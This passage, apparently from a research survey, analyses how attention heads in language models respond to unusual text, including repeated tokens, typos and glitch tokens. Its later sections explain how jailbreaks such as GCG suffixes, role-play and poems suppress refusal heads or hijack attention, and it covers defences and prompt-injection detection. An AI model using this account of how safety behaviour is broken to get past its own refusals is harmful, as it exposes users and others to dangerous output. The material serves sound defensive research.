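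Some newer language models have a gate that lets a head output nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that this removes the reason for a sink, so findings about dormant heads in Llama 2 may not carry over to such models. It also describes a disagreement over whether a sink is a null position for heads with nothing useful to attend to or a place where the model stores information to collect later. The copying model fits the null-position view, but it has only one layer, so there is no later layer that could collect stored information.

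### Individual heads and model-wide averages

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* appears to reach the opposite conclusion about subject matter. It found that the share of heads with a sink barely changed across 17 text sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia, legal texts and emails. The researchers tested four models, including Llama 2 7B, on 100 samples from each source. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight was above 0.3, usually on texts of 64 tokens.

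Both results can be true. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so one head changes the total by only 0.1 percentage points. Other heads can also change in the opposite direction, and these changes can cancel out in the total. Guo's team found that head 28 in the same layer is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub, while head 20 shows no difference between them. The total also doesn't reflect changes that stay above the threshold, so a head whose average weight on the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.4 still counts as having a sink.

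Weight on the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is dormant. In Llama 2, dormant heads tend to use the first full stop or similar mark as a second sink. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared first-token weight with 11 other scores based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs. They tested 14 models on MMLU, using each score to select heads separately for every question and then removing those heads.

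When the researchers chose heads by first-token weight, they could remove an average of 4.6% of them while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they used the best of the other 11 scores for each model, they could remove 12.2%. Picking the best of 11 gives those scores an advantage, but one score, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, came first in eight of the 14 models. The gap was widest in the OLMo 2 family. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the researchers could remove 19.5% of heads by output length but only 1.5% by first-token weight.

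First-token weight also varied more between tests than output length did. The team selected 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which required a first-token weight threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The selected heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU but included many in early layers on PIQA. For output length, the threshold stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests the team tried, and the distribution of selected heads across layers was stable.

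Prompt length may account for some of this, because average weight on the first token tends to fall as texts get longer, and the team's MMLU prompts included five worked examples while its PIQA prompts had none. Even so, the comparison suggests that a study of unusual text should measure what heads output, because a stable set of dormant heads can seem to change when judged by attention weights alone.

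### Random and repeated tokens

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* measured the percentage of heads with a sink on random tokens, which have no grammar or topic, and on a single repeated token, which also has no variety.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
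| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Sinks do not require meaningful text. One reason may be that a sink's attention score hardly depends on which token is attending to it. Guo and colleagues added each of 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and ran the results through OLMo 7B. In the layer they examined, the added token's attention scores for the two sinks (the first token and the full stop) varied far less than its scores for the other words.

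Still, in all four models, fewer heads had a sink when the input was random tokens. In Mistral 7B, the drop was equivalent to about 230 of its 1,024 heads. Under the null-position view, one might expect the opposite, since random text should give heads less to do. The measure does not show where those heads attended instead.

The zeros in the last column follow from how Llama and Mistral models represent position. They use rotary position encoding, which affects only the comparison between queries and keys. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

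1. Every copy of the token starts with the same vector, so all the copies have the same value vector in the first layer.
2. A head's output is an average of value vectors, with weights that sum to 1. If the value vectors are all the same, so is the average, whatever the weights.
3. All copies therefore leave the first layer with identical vectors, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

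The first token normally acquires an unusually long residual stream vector, which helps make it an attention sink. When the text repeats a single token, every copy acquires the same long vector, so no copy stands out and attention spreads across them.

GPT-2 is an exception because it adds a different learned vector to the token at each position, which keeps the first copy distinct. Swapping the vectors for positions 1 and 5 in GPT-2 XL moved the sink. The share of heads with a sink at position 1 fell from 62% to 1%, and 58% of heads now had one at position 5.

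When a text repeats one token, inserting a single different token can bring back the attention sink at the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found no heads with this sink in any of five models when the text was one repeated token. Inserting a different token raised the share of heads with the sink to between 68% and 80% in Llama 2 7B and between 42% and 55% in Qwen2 7B. Tokens after the inserted one can mix its value with the others, while the first token can attend only to itself, so its value stays unmixed. This does not explain every model, since the share in Pythia-1B stayed near zero.

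*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a start marker also form attention sinks at the first position, so at least one cause of these sinks must be independent of the marker's learned vector.

### Why long repetition makes some models fail

Some models that are asked to keep repeating a word eventually produce unrelated text instead. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the mechanism that creates sinks. They worked mainly on Llama 2 7B, where the sink normally forms as follows:

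1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads tend to attend to tokens different from the current one, but the first token has only itself to attend to. Its output therefore differs from that of later tokens, so clearly that a single neuron can separate the two groups.
2. In the next layer, two MLP neurons respond to the mark and greatly lengthen the token's residual stream vector. Yona's team calls them sink neurons.
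3. Heads in later layers give the lengthened vector a large share of their attention.

The first step detects a token that has no different tokens to attend to, rather than position itself. A token late in a long run of identical words is in nearly the same situation, so the first layer marks it, the sink neurons lengthen its vector, and later heads attend to it as if it were the start of the text.

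In the earlier test with one repeated token, the copies were identical from the start. In a normal prompt, other text comes before the repeated word, so the effect builds up gradually. If ten opening tokens each score 3 higher than each copy of the repeated word, together they receive 67% of a head's attention when there are 100 copies, but only 2% when there are 10,000. This is the softmax dispersion described earlier, and as a result the repeated word almost entirely determines the head's output.

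Yona and colleagues proved that when a fixed opening is followed by copies of one token, the model's final vector for the last copy approaches the vector it would compute for that token alone as the number of copies grows. The theorem covers any bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, including the rotary encoding in all the models they tested. It is a result about a limit, so it doesn't give the number of copies a particular model needs to get close. The team found that for four words in Llama 2, the first attention layer's output came close to its output for the word alone well within the model's context length.

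The evidence for the sink neurons comes from ablation. Setting their outputs to zero shortened the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated words. The team saw this in Llama 2, an earlier and a later Llama model, and Mistral 7B, though the neurons and the layer varied. Guo's team had found consistent evidence in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the MLP from either of the first two layers eliminated the start marker's unusually long vector, but removing any other single layer did not.

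While the model processes a prompt, a small repair records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and uses that value at every later position. The first token keeps its sink, but repeated words can no longer create new ones through that neuron. The researchers demonstrated the repair with sample outputs and did not report a success rate.

Yona and colleagues also checked for side effects on five standard benchmarks. Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. Mistral's score fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and Llama 1 lost 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They call the changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral's consistent fall may reflect a small but real loss in performance.

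Their explanation is incomplete. Repeating some words, including "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2, so something besides repetition must matter. The first layer's exact behaviour was also specific to that model. The repair addresses only one consequence of the theorem, because the vectors for the repeated words still become harder to tell apart as the run gets longer.

### Misspelled words

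A typo changes a word's spelling and often the number of tokens it occupies, so comparing only the clean and misspelled versions cannot show which change affected a head. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, added a control for this. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, here "cygnet". The typo version might contain "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The control kept the correct spelling but split it into the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung".

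The team tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using only definitions that each model answered correctly without typos. For each head, they measured how concentrated its attention was, from spread evenly to focused on one token, and adjusted for the number of tokens available. They then calculated

change = concentration with typo − max(concentration when clean, concentration when split)

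The largest decreases in attention concentration were about ten times as large as the largest increases. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that "typo heads", the heads with the largest changes, help correct typos by attending widely to the context.

But the formula makes this result more likely. A head's change is positive only if its attention is more concentrated with the typo than in both controls, but negative if it is less concentrated than in even one of them. If a head's concentration is 0.50 on clean text, 0.60 on split text and 0.55 with the typo, the formula gives −0.05, even though the typo value is halfway between the controls. Some supposed typo heads may therefore respond mainly to how a word is split.

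The team next removed the 1.5% of heads that changed most in three Gemma 2 models and, in a separate test, the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and input | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Typo heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 100 | 87 | 81 |
| 2B, one typo | 86 | 80 | 75 |
| 9B, clean | 100 | 80 | 89 |
| 9B, one typo | 93 | 76 | 81 |
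| 27B, clean | 100 | 35 | 69 |
| 27B, one typo | 95 | 33 | 67 |

If these heads specialised in correcting typos, removing them should do more damage when there is a typo. In the 9B model, it did only slightly more, with accuracy falling by 12 points on misspelled definitions and 11 on clean ones. The other two models showed more damage on clean definitions. Accuracy fell by 19 points on clean definitions and 11 on misspelled ones in the 2B model, and by 31 and 28 points in the 27B model. In the two larger models, removing random heads also did more damage than removing typo heads. The team ran each experiment only once, so a random selection that happened to include a very important head could have distorted the comparison.

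The results were somewhat clearer for MLP neurons. Removing the 0.5% that responded most to typos lowered the 2B model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while accuracy was 87% after removing random neurons. But removing the typo-responsive neurons also lowered accuracy on clean definitions, to 84%, so the model uses them for text without typos too. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish components that correct typos from components that typos disrupt.

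*Word Form Matters* (2025) studied words with scrambled letters and found that certain heads, including two in the lowest layer, consistently attended to the form of the scrambled word. More heads did so as the scrambling increased, and such heads appeared in models of different sizes. Because the finding concerns only where heads attend, it doesn't show whether they help the model recover the word. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsuji's result, because a few heads could focus on the scrambled word while others spread their attention more widely.

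### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model cannot handle properly. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused strange output in GPT-2 and GPT-J. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the chat version of Llama 2 7B could repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and counted every failure as a glitch. This broad definition covered 6,425 tokens, about one in five.

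The team compared attention weights on prompts containing glitch tokens with weights on an equal number of prompts containing normal tokens. The two distributions differed, most strongly in layers 19 to 31 of the model's 32. Examples from two other models also showed a difference between glitch and normal tokens. In Qwen 7B, weights for normal tokens were mostly between 0 and 0.2, while those for glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1.

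This is good evidence that attention changes, but we can infer little from it about what heads do. A distribution of weights does not show which tokens received them, so the high values in Qwen could reflect more attention to a sink or to the glitch token itself. Glitch tokens may also be rarer than the normal tokens in the comparison, and rare tokens might affect attention even when the model can repeat them.

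Zhang and colleagues also developed a fix that adjusts MLP activity to more closely resemble the activity for normal tokens. With this fix, five models could repeat an average of 50% of their glitch tokens. The team did not adjust attention patterns, to avoid disrupting the relations between tokens. The experiment therefore shows that MLPs help cause many of these failures, but it did not test whether attention heads do too.

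### Confusing and ungrammatical sentences

In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb must agree with "key", although the plural "cabinets" is closer. People sometimes write "are" in such sentences, and language models struggle with them too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the possibility that models rely on narrower patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule of agreement. Its evidence comes from models' performance on different sentence types during training, so it does not identify any attention heads.

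Earlier work on heads found few consistent effects. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) switched the subject between singular and plural and measured how much of the effect passed through each head. Heads in the upper-middle layers accounted for most of the positive and negative effects, but these effects varied between sentence structures and, according to the paper, may simply be noise. Setting values to zero produced more consistent trends, but two heads in lower layers always attended to the second and fifth words of the prompt, which suggests they followed position rather than grammar.

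Yao and colleagues later found a single influential agreement head in Pythia-1b, which shows that clearer results are possible in at least some models. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) avoided the problem of choosing among heads by training a model with only one. The head learned to link verbs to their subjects. Measures of difficulty based on its attention also reproduced interference seen in human readers, both from words with similar meanings and from words in similar grammatical roles. This makes the network a useful model of human reading, but it provides little evidence about how the many heads of a large model share the task.

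Fewer studies have examined how individual heads respond to ungrammatical text. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) studies what it calls "robustness heads" in translation models. It adds up how much attention these heads give from an ungrammatical word to nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The interpretation assumes that models attend to the words that matter for a prediction, an assumption Jain and Wallace challenged.

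There is the least evidence about sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, such as "The purple idea drank a staircase". Tests on random tokens are a poor substitute, because random tokens lack both grammar and meaning. Mistral's loss of attention sinks on random tokens could come from the lack of either one.

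## What jailbreak prompts do to attention heads

A jailbreak prompt usually combines a harmful request with other text that gets the model to comply. The added text could draw attention away from the request, contribute more than the request to what heads copy, or switch off heads that normally lead to a refusal. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these, but they measured different things at different tokens, and some of their conclusions seem to conflict. Most of this work uses open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, because the measurements require access to a model's internals.

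### Attention to the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request gets when the model is about to start its reply. For each head, they added up the attention weights that the last input token gives to the tokens of the request. They did this for the request alone and again with jailbreak text added:

attention rate = attention to the request in the jailbreak prompt / attention to the request alone

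For example, if a head gives the request 0.20 of its attention when the request stands alone and 0.06 when it is in the jailbreak prompt, the attention rate is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3.

The team used 100 harmful requests and four models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In the first experiment, the jailbreak text was a 60-token GCG suffix, a gibberish-looking string that an algorithm optimises for a particular model. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate across heads fell from about 0.8 with the initial suffix to about 0.3 with the optimised one. It also fell in the other three models. The team calls this drop "attention slipping".

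Some of this drop could come from the added length alone. If a suffix leaves the attention scores of all the other tokens unchanged, the softmax formula gives

attention rate = 1 − share of attention that the suffix receives

On this assumption, the suffix gets 20% of the attention at the start and 70% at the end. The suffix has 60 tokens in both cases, so its length could explain the drop from 1 to 0.8 but not the drop from 0.8 to 0.3. For the second drop, the score of every suffix token would have to rise by about 2.2. The request's scores don't have to fall, so "slipping" may be a misleading name.

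For this attack and two others, Hu and colleagues also replaced varying shares of the jailbreak text with the filler token "x". As they restored more of the real text, the attention rate fell and the attacks succeeded more often. This is further evidence that length alone does not explain the effect. But a row of identical fillers may attract less attention than varied text of any kind, so harmless sentences of the same length would have been a better control.

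A larger problem is that the loss of attention may not determine whether a jailbreak works. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that harmful wrappers (the text placed around a request) consistently drew attention, but did so equally whether or not the model complied. In the experiments on slipping, attention and success may have changed together only because both depend on the wording.

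#### Sharpening attention as a defence

Hu and colleagues tried to counter slipping by sharpening attention with a temperature below 1, much as Veličković's team did for long lists. They compared this with two existing defences. Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of suspicious tokens, and SmoothLLM makes small random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. The table gives averages over the four models. All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the undefended models. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to ordinary prompts over an older model's answers.

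| Defence | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 83.2 |
| Attention sharpening | 51 | 80.7 |
| Token Highlighter | 48 | 82.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 29 | 66.1 |

Sharpening needs no extra computation, but its effect varied widely between models. With it, 28% of the jailbreaks still worked on Gemma and 75% on Mistral. When the team generated new suffixes against the defended models, the average success rate was 34% with moderate sharpening and 23% with strong sharpening, compared with 42% without sharpening.

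These results don't confirm that slipping causes jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening might restore attention to the request, so that the model refuses. Or it might concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, so that the model attends too little to the request to answer it usefully.

An earlier form of the idea appears in *Pruning for Protection* (2024), which removed some of the weights from several models. Resistance to jailbreaks peaked when 20% of the weights were removed, as did the share of attention that the tokens of the harmful request gave to each other.

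### How much the added text contributes

Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a head copies. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore measured contributions. They worked mainly with GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's message and mark where the reply begins. At the last of these, the team calculated a dominance score for each part of the prompt:

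dominance = (contribution of the part · total attention output) / (length of total attention output)²

This is the contribution share that Cunningham and Muça Cirone used, but calculated for a group of tokens and for all the heads in a layer together. The scores of all the parts sum to 1, and a part that pushes against the total has a negative score. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

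| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (4, 0) | 0.80 |
| Request | (−1, 1) | −0.10 |
| Everything else | (1, 1) | 0.30 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 1.00 |

The team first used attention knockout to find which route the suffix's influence takes. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention to the suffix from different groups of later tokens. Blocking it from the template tokens made nearly every jailbreak fail, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally. The result mostly held when the team supplied the opening words of the reply, so the suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening.

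Next they took 300 pairs of jailbreak prompts, one successful and one failed for the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed run made most of the failed jailbreaks succeed. The patch replaced the entire attention output at those tokens, including contributions from the request itself, so this result is weaker evidence about the suffix than the knockout result.

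Ben-Tov and colleagues then took 30 harmful requests and compared GCG suffixes with other added text, including random characters, ordinary sentences, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the others, and the request contributed much less than usual. Every prompt had text after the request, so extra text alone cannot explain the difference. The hand-written jailbreak was also less dominant than the GCG suffixes, so extreme dominance is probably a feature of optimised suffixes rather than of jailbreaks in general.

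Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20. The trend persisted among attempts that ended in a refusal, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model's compliance.

To block these attacks, the team shrank some of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, reducing the 1% with the largest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to a suffix. The table gives percentages before and after the change. AlpacaEval is the source of the win rate in the previous table, and MMLU is the multiple-choice test.

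| Model | Successful jailbreaks | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

This defence shrinks the contributions with the largest attention weights, whereas sharpening makes the largest weights larger, yet both stop many GCG attacks. This is possibly because an optimised suffix depends on the exact computation of the model it was made for, so many different disturbances could break it. The success of a defence is therefore weak evidence for the theory that inspired it. The knockout experiment is much better evidence that the suffix works through the template tokens.

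### Heads that jailbreaks suppress or strengthen

Other researchers study what individual heads write into the residual stream. They usually start from the refusal direction, along which a model's internal vectors differ between harmful and harmless requests. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction mediates refusal. They also found that adversarial suffixes suppress it and redirect the attention of the heads that contribute to it.

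Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for differences among those heads. They found the refusal direction in a middle layer and traced it back through the OV circuits of earlier heads. They then scored each head by how strongly its output at the end of the instruction pushed towards refusal, and compared the scores on harmless prompts, on harmful requests the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside successful jailbreaks.

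For each head, they measured how much the scores from two kinds of prompt overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Here p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the scores. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The team kept the heads whose overlap between harmless and refused prompts was below 0.5. If a head's overlap between refused and jailbroken prompts was also below 0.5, they counted it as suppressed or strengthened by the jailbreak.

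| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of refused and jailbroken prompts | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads analysed | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Stable heads | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed heads | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Strengthened heads | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, over 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The 70B model had a similar arrangement.

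The samples are small because the team started with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts per model and kept only those that turned a refusal into compliance. The number of heads in each group also depends heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3 8B, a threshold of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and 0.6 gives 45. Because the comparison leaves out failed jailbreaks, it cannot separate changes that make a jailbreak succeed from changes that any jailbreak text would cause.

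#### Whether suppression causes compliance

Yin and colleagues gave models harmful requests with no jailbreak text and reduced how much the heads that jailbreaks suppress contributed to refusal. The models then complied with most requests they would normally refuse. The same change to randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, although the team notes that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

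Jailbreaks reduced activity in the middle layers to 56% of its level on refused requests in Llama 2, and to 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the strengthened heads during jailbreaks lowered this activity by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. A successful jailbreak therefore weakens the activity without eliminating it, and most of what remains comes from components other than the strengthened heads.

#### What the surviving signal responds to

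The team also calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the heads' scores. The words of the harmful request affected suppressed and strengthened heads about equally, but the jailbreak text lowered the typical score of suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of strengthened heads by about the same amount.

Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that strengthened heads sustain an internal signal of harm. But these heads may be responding mainly to suspicious wording in the jailbreak text rather than to the request itself. Putting the same text around harmless requests would help settle the question.

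A detector that the team built from the surviving signals raises the same doubt. It uses a much wider set of components than the strengthened heads. On ten datasets, the version for Llama 3 8B had an average F1 score of 0.888, slightly better than the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained specifically to recognise harmful content. But it correctly classified as harmless only 42% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems often reject them. The signals it uses evidently reflect how dangerous a prompt looks as well as how harmful it is.

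### Heads that favour refusal or continuation

A chat model first learns to continue text and later to refuse some requests. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreaks that exploit the conflict between these two kinds of training. It used path patching on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to find the heads that most affected the model's next token.

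The team then set the output of each important head to zero. They called a head a safety head if jailbreaks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if jailbreaks succeeded less often. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads in Llama 2 by five cut the jailbreak success rate from 16% to 4% on one set of requests and from 58% to 16% on another. Amplifying continuation heads raised the success rate.

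In Llama 2, the most influential heads were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Yin and colleagues analysed the same model only up to layer 14, so they could not have found these heads. The two teams may have identified different stages of one process, or different jailbreaks may affect different heads.

#### Recognising harm and refusing

A safety head could help a model recognise that a request is harmful, or it could help produce the refusal. Deng and colleagues separated these roles with a reversed task, in which the model had to give an accepting answer if a request was harmful and a refusing answer if it was harmless. A model that recognises harm but refuses automatically would get the harmful requests wrong. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model identified correctly.

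| Output of safety heads | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 51.5 | 97.1 |
| Normal | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Multiplied by 2 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| Multiplied by 4 | 95.2 | 57.1 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 96.2 | 44.6 |

In Llama 2, safety heads seem to help the model recognise harm, because its performance falls when they are removed and improves when their outputs are amplified. Qwen recognises harm equally well without its safety heads. When their outputs are amplified strongly, Qwen probably refuses even where the task calls for acceptance. Multiplying an output by four or five may also disrupt the model more generally, so Qwen's unchanged score after removal is clearer evidence that its safety heads are not needed for recognising harm. The term "safety head" therefore covers at least two different functions, even though the same test identified the heads in both models.

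The team also built a defence that steers each new token towards what the model would write with stronger safety heads, and away from what it would write with stronger continuation heads. On a set of 100 harmful requests, this lowered the jailbreak success rate from 26% to 11% in Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen. Steering with random heads lowered it only to 24% and 30%. The defence also reduced Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5 to 61.6. A copy of Qwen trained to imitate the steered model scored 71.9 and complied with only 8% of the jailbreaks. The jailbreak tests limited replies to 32 tokens, so they would not detect a model that refuses at first and complies later.

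#### Other tests of safety-related heads

Several other studies found that changing heads affects safety. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Removing only 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. The paper warns that self-repair limits what such removals can achieve. In a Llama 2 chat model, *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) found a compact circuit of heads and MLPs that makes the model agree to jailbreak prompts. Ablating this circuit made the model more resistant to them.

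*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found no link between attention to the wrapper and compliance, but it did find that removing carefully chosen heads reduced compliance while leaving the model's behaviour on harmless prompts mostly unchanged. Scaling the outputs of those heads by factors from 0.5 to 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, so a head can matter for compliance even if small changes to it do little.

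Safety may depend on so few heads because of how developers train models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that removing certain heads greatly weakened a model's safety behaviour. It also introduced a training method that spreads this behaviour over more heads, which made models more robust to the same kind of removal.

### Harmful requests written as poems

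Some jailbreaks are readable and contain no obvious attack text. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of 1,197 harmful requests in prose and to 46.9% of 1,200 versions written as poems. No single poetic device accounted for the difference.

The researchers recorded attention from the first 50 tokens of each reply to the prompt. They divided the reply into three phases, the layers into four groups, and the words of the prompt into six types, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. This gave 72 numbers per prompt (3 × 4 × 6). They then trained simple classifiers on these numbers.

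| What the classifier predicted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 98.5 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, prose only | 67.3 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, poems only | 65.8 |

A classifier could therefore tell from attention whether a prompt was a poem, but it could predict whether the answer would be unsafe only somewhat better than chance. This weak result is surprising because the measurements were taken while the model was already writing a refusal or an answer.

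The poems were also, on average, 3.3 times as long as the prose versions. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged attention over the tokens of each type to control for length, but each token in a longer prompt still tends to get less attention, so the classifier could have recognised many poems by their length.

The low accuracy for unsafe answers may also have a technical explanation. At each token, the researchers kept only the largest attention weight from any of the 40 heads in a layer. If a few heads behaved differently before unsafe answers, this step could have hidden the difference. They suggest that safety depends heavily on components other than attention, such as MLPs. That may be true, but they didn't test it by changing any heads or MLPs.

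### Whether the request loses its influence

Hu et al. and Ben-Tov et al. found that a harmful request loses much of its influence in a successful jailbreak, while Yin et al. found that signals of harm persist. The table compares what the main studies did.

| Study | Measured | Where | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Attention weights on the request | Last input token | Sharpened attention |
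| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Contributions of request and suffix | Last template token | Knockout, patching, shrinking contributions |
| Yin and colleagues | How strongly each head pushes towards refusal | End of the instruction | Suppressed chosen heads |
| Deng and colleagues | Effect of each head on the next token | Model's output | Path patching, zeroing, scaling |
| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Attention weights on six types of word | First 50 reply tokens | None |

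The conflict between the first three studies probably owes more to what they measured than to where they measured it, since all three took their measurements close to the point where the reply begins. The first two measured which tokens a head's information came from, while the third measured whether the head's output pushed towards refusal. A head could attend mostly to suspicious jailbreak text rather than the request and still push towards refusal. The finding that jailbreak text activates the strengthened heads fits this explanation well.

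Information about the request can also reach the final token indirectly. An earlier head may have stored at some other token the information that the request is harmful, much as early heads in Wang's circuit passed on the position of a name. The final token could then get this information by attending to that token, without attending to the request.

According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the instruction tokens and refusal at the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the model's judgement that the request was harmful.

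*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that act on the beginning of the reply and leave the prompt unchanged. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the model's representation of the prompt is the same with and without the attack. In Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters), such an attack reduced refusals from 100% to 15%, even though a classifier could perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests using that representation. A model can therefore comply with a harmful request even when its representation of the prompt contains clear information that the request is harmful.

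Results also depend on the jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) measured separate signals for harmfulness and refusal while models read three kinds of jailbreak. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which another language model writes the prompts, suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as computer code, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again during the reply, but too late to prevent the model from answering. Studies that use different attacks could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they took the same measurements at the same token.

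Differences between layers may also contribute, but these studies cannot isolate their effect. In one example from Gemma 2 2B, the request's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. In the Llama models, the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The layer numbers are not directly comparable because the models and attacks differed.

Larger models may also behave differently. Yin and colleagues had to suppress many more heads in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model to get a similar effect, so the 70B model's refusals seem to depend less on a handful of heads. They obtained only 40 usable pairs from the 70B model because so few jailbreaks worked on it.

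The role of attention heads in refusal also depends on the model's architecture. Zamba2 is a hybrid model that combines attention with Mamba, another method of carrying information along a text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) removed a refusal-related direction from each part separately. The measured effect on refusal was 93.3% for the Mamba part and 16.7% for the attention part, where a random direction gave 8.9%. In such a model, a study of attention heads alone would miss most of the mechanism behind refusal.

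## Detecting prompt injection and hidden triggers from attention

If attacks shift attention in a regular way, a detector built from one set of prompts should also detect attacks in another, so detectors can test whether the shift is regular. A detector can work even if nobody knows why attention shifted, but the same heads have to shift in the same direction on text not used to build it.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC may still need a new threshold for each application.

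### Attention Tracker

An application that handles outside text typically gives the model an instruction, such as "Translate this email into French", followed by the data. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared where the last token of such prompts attends with and without an injected instruction in the data. In some heads, attention moved from the original instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

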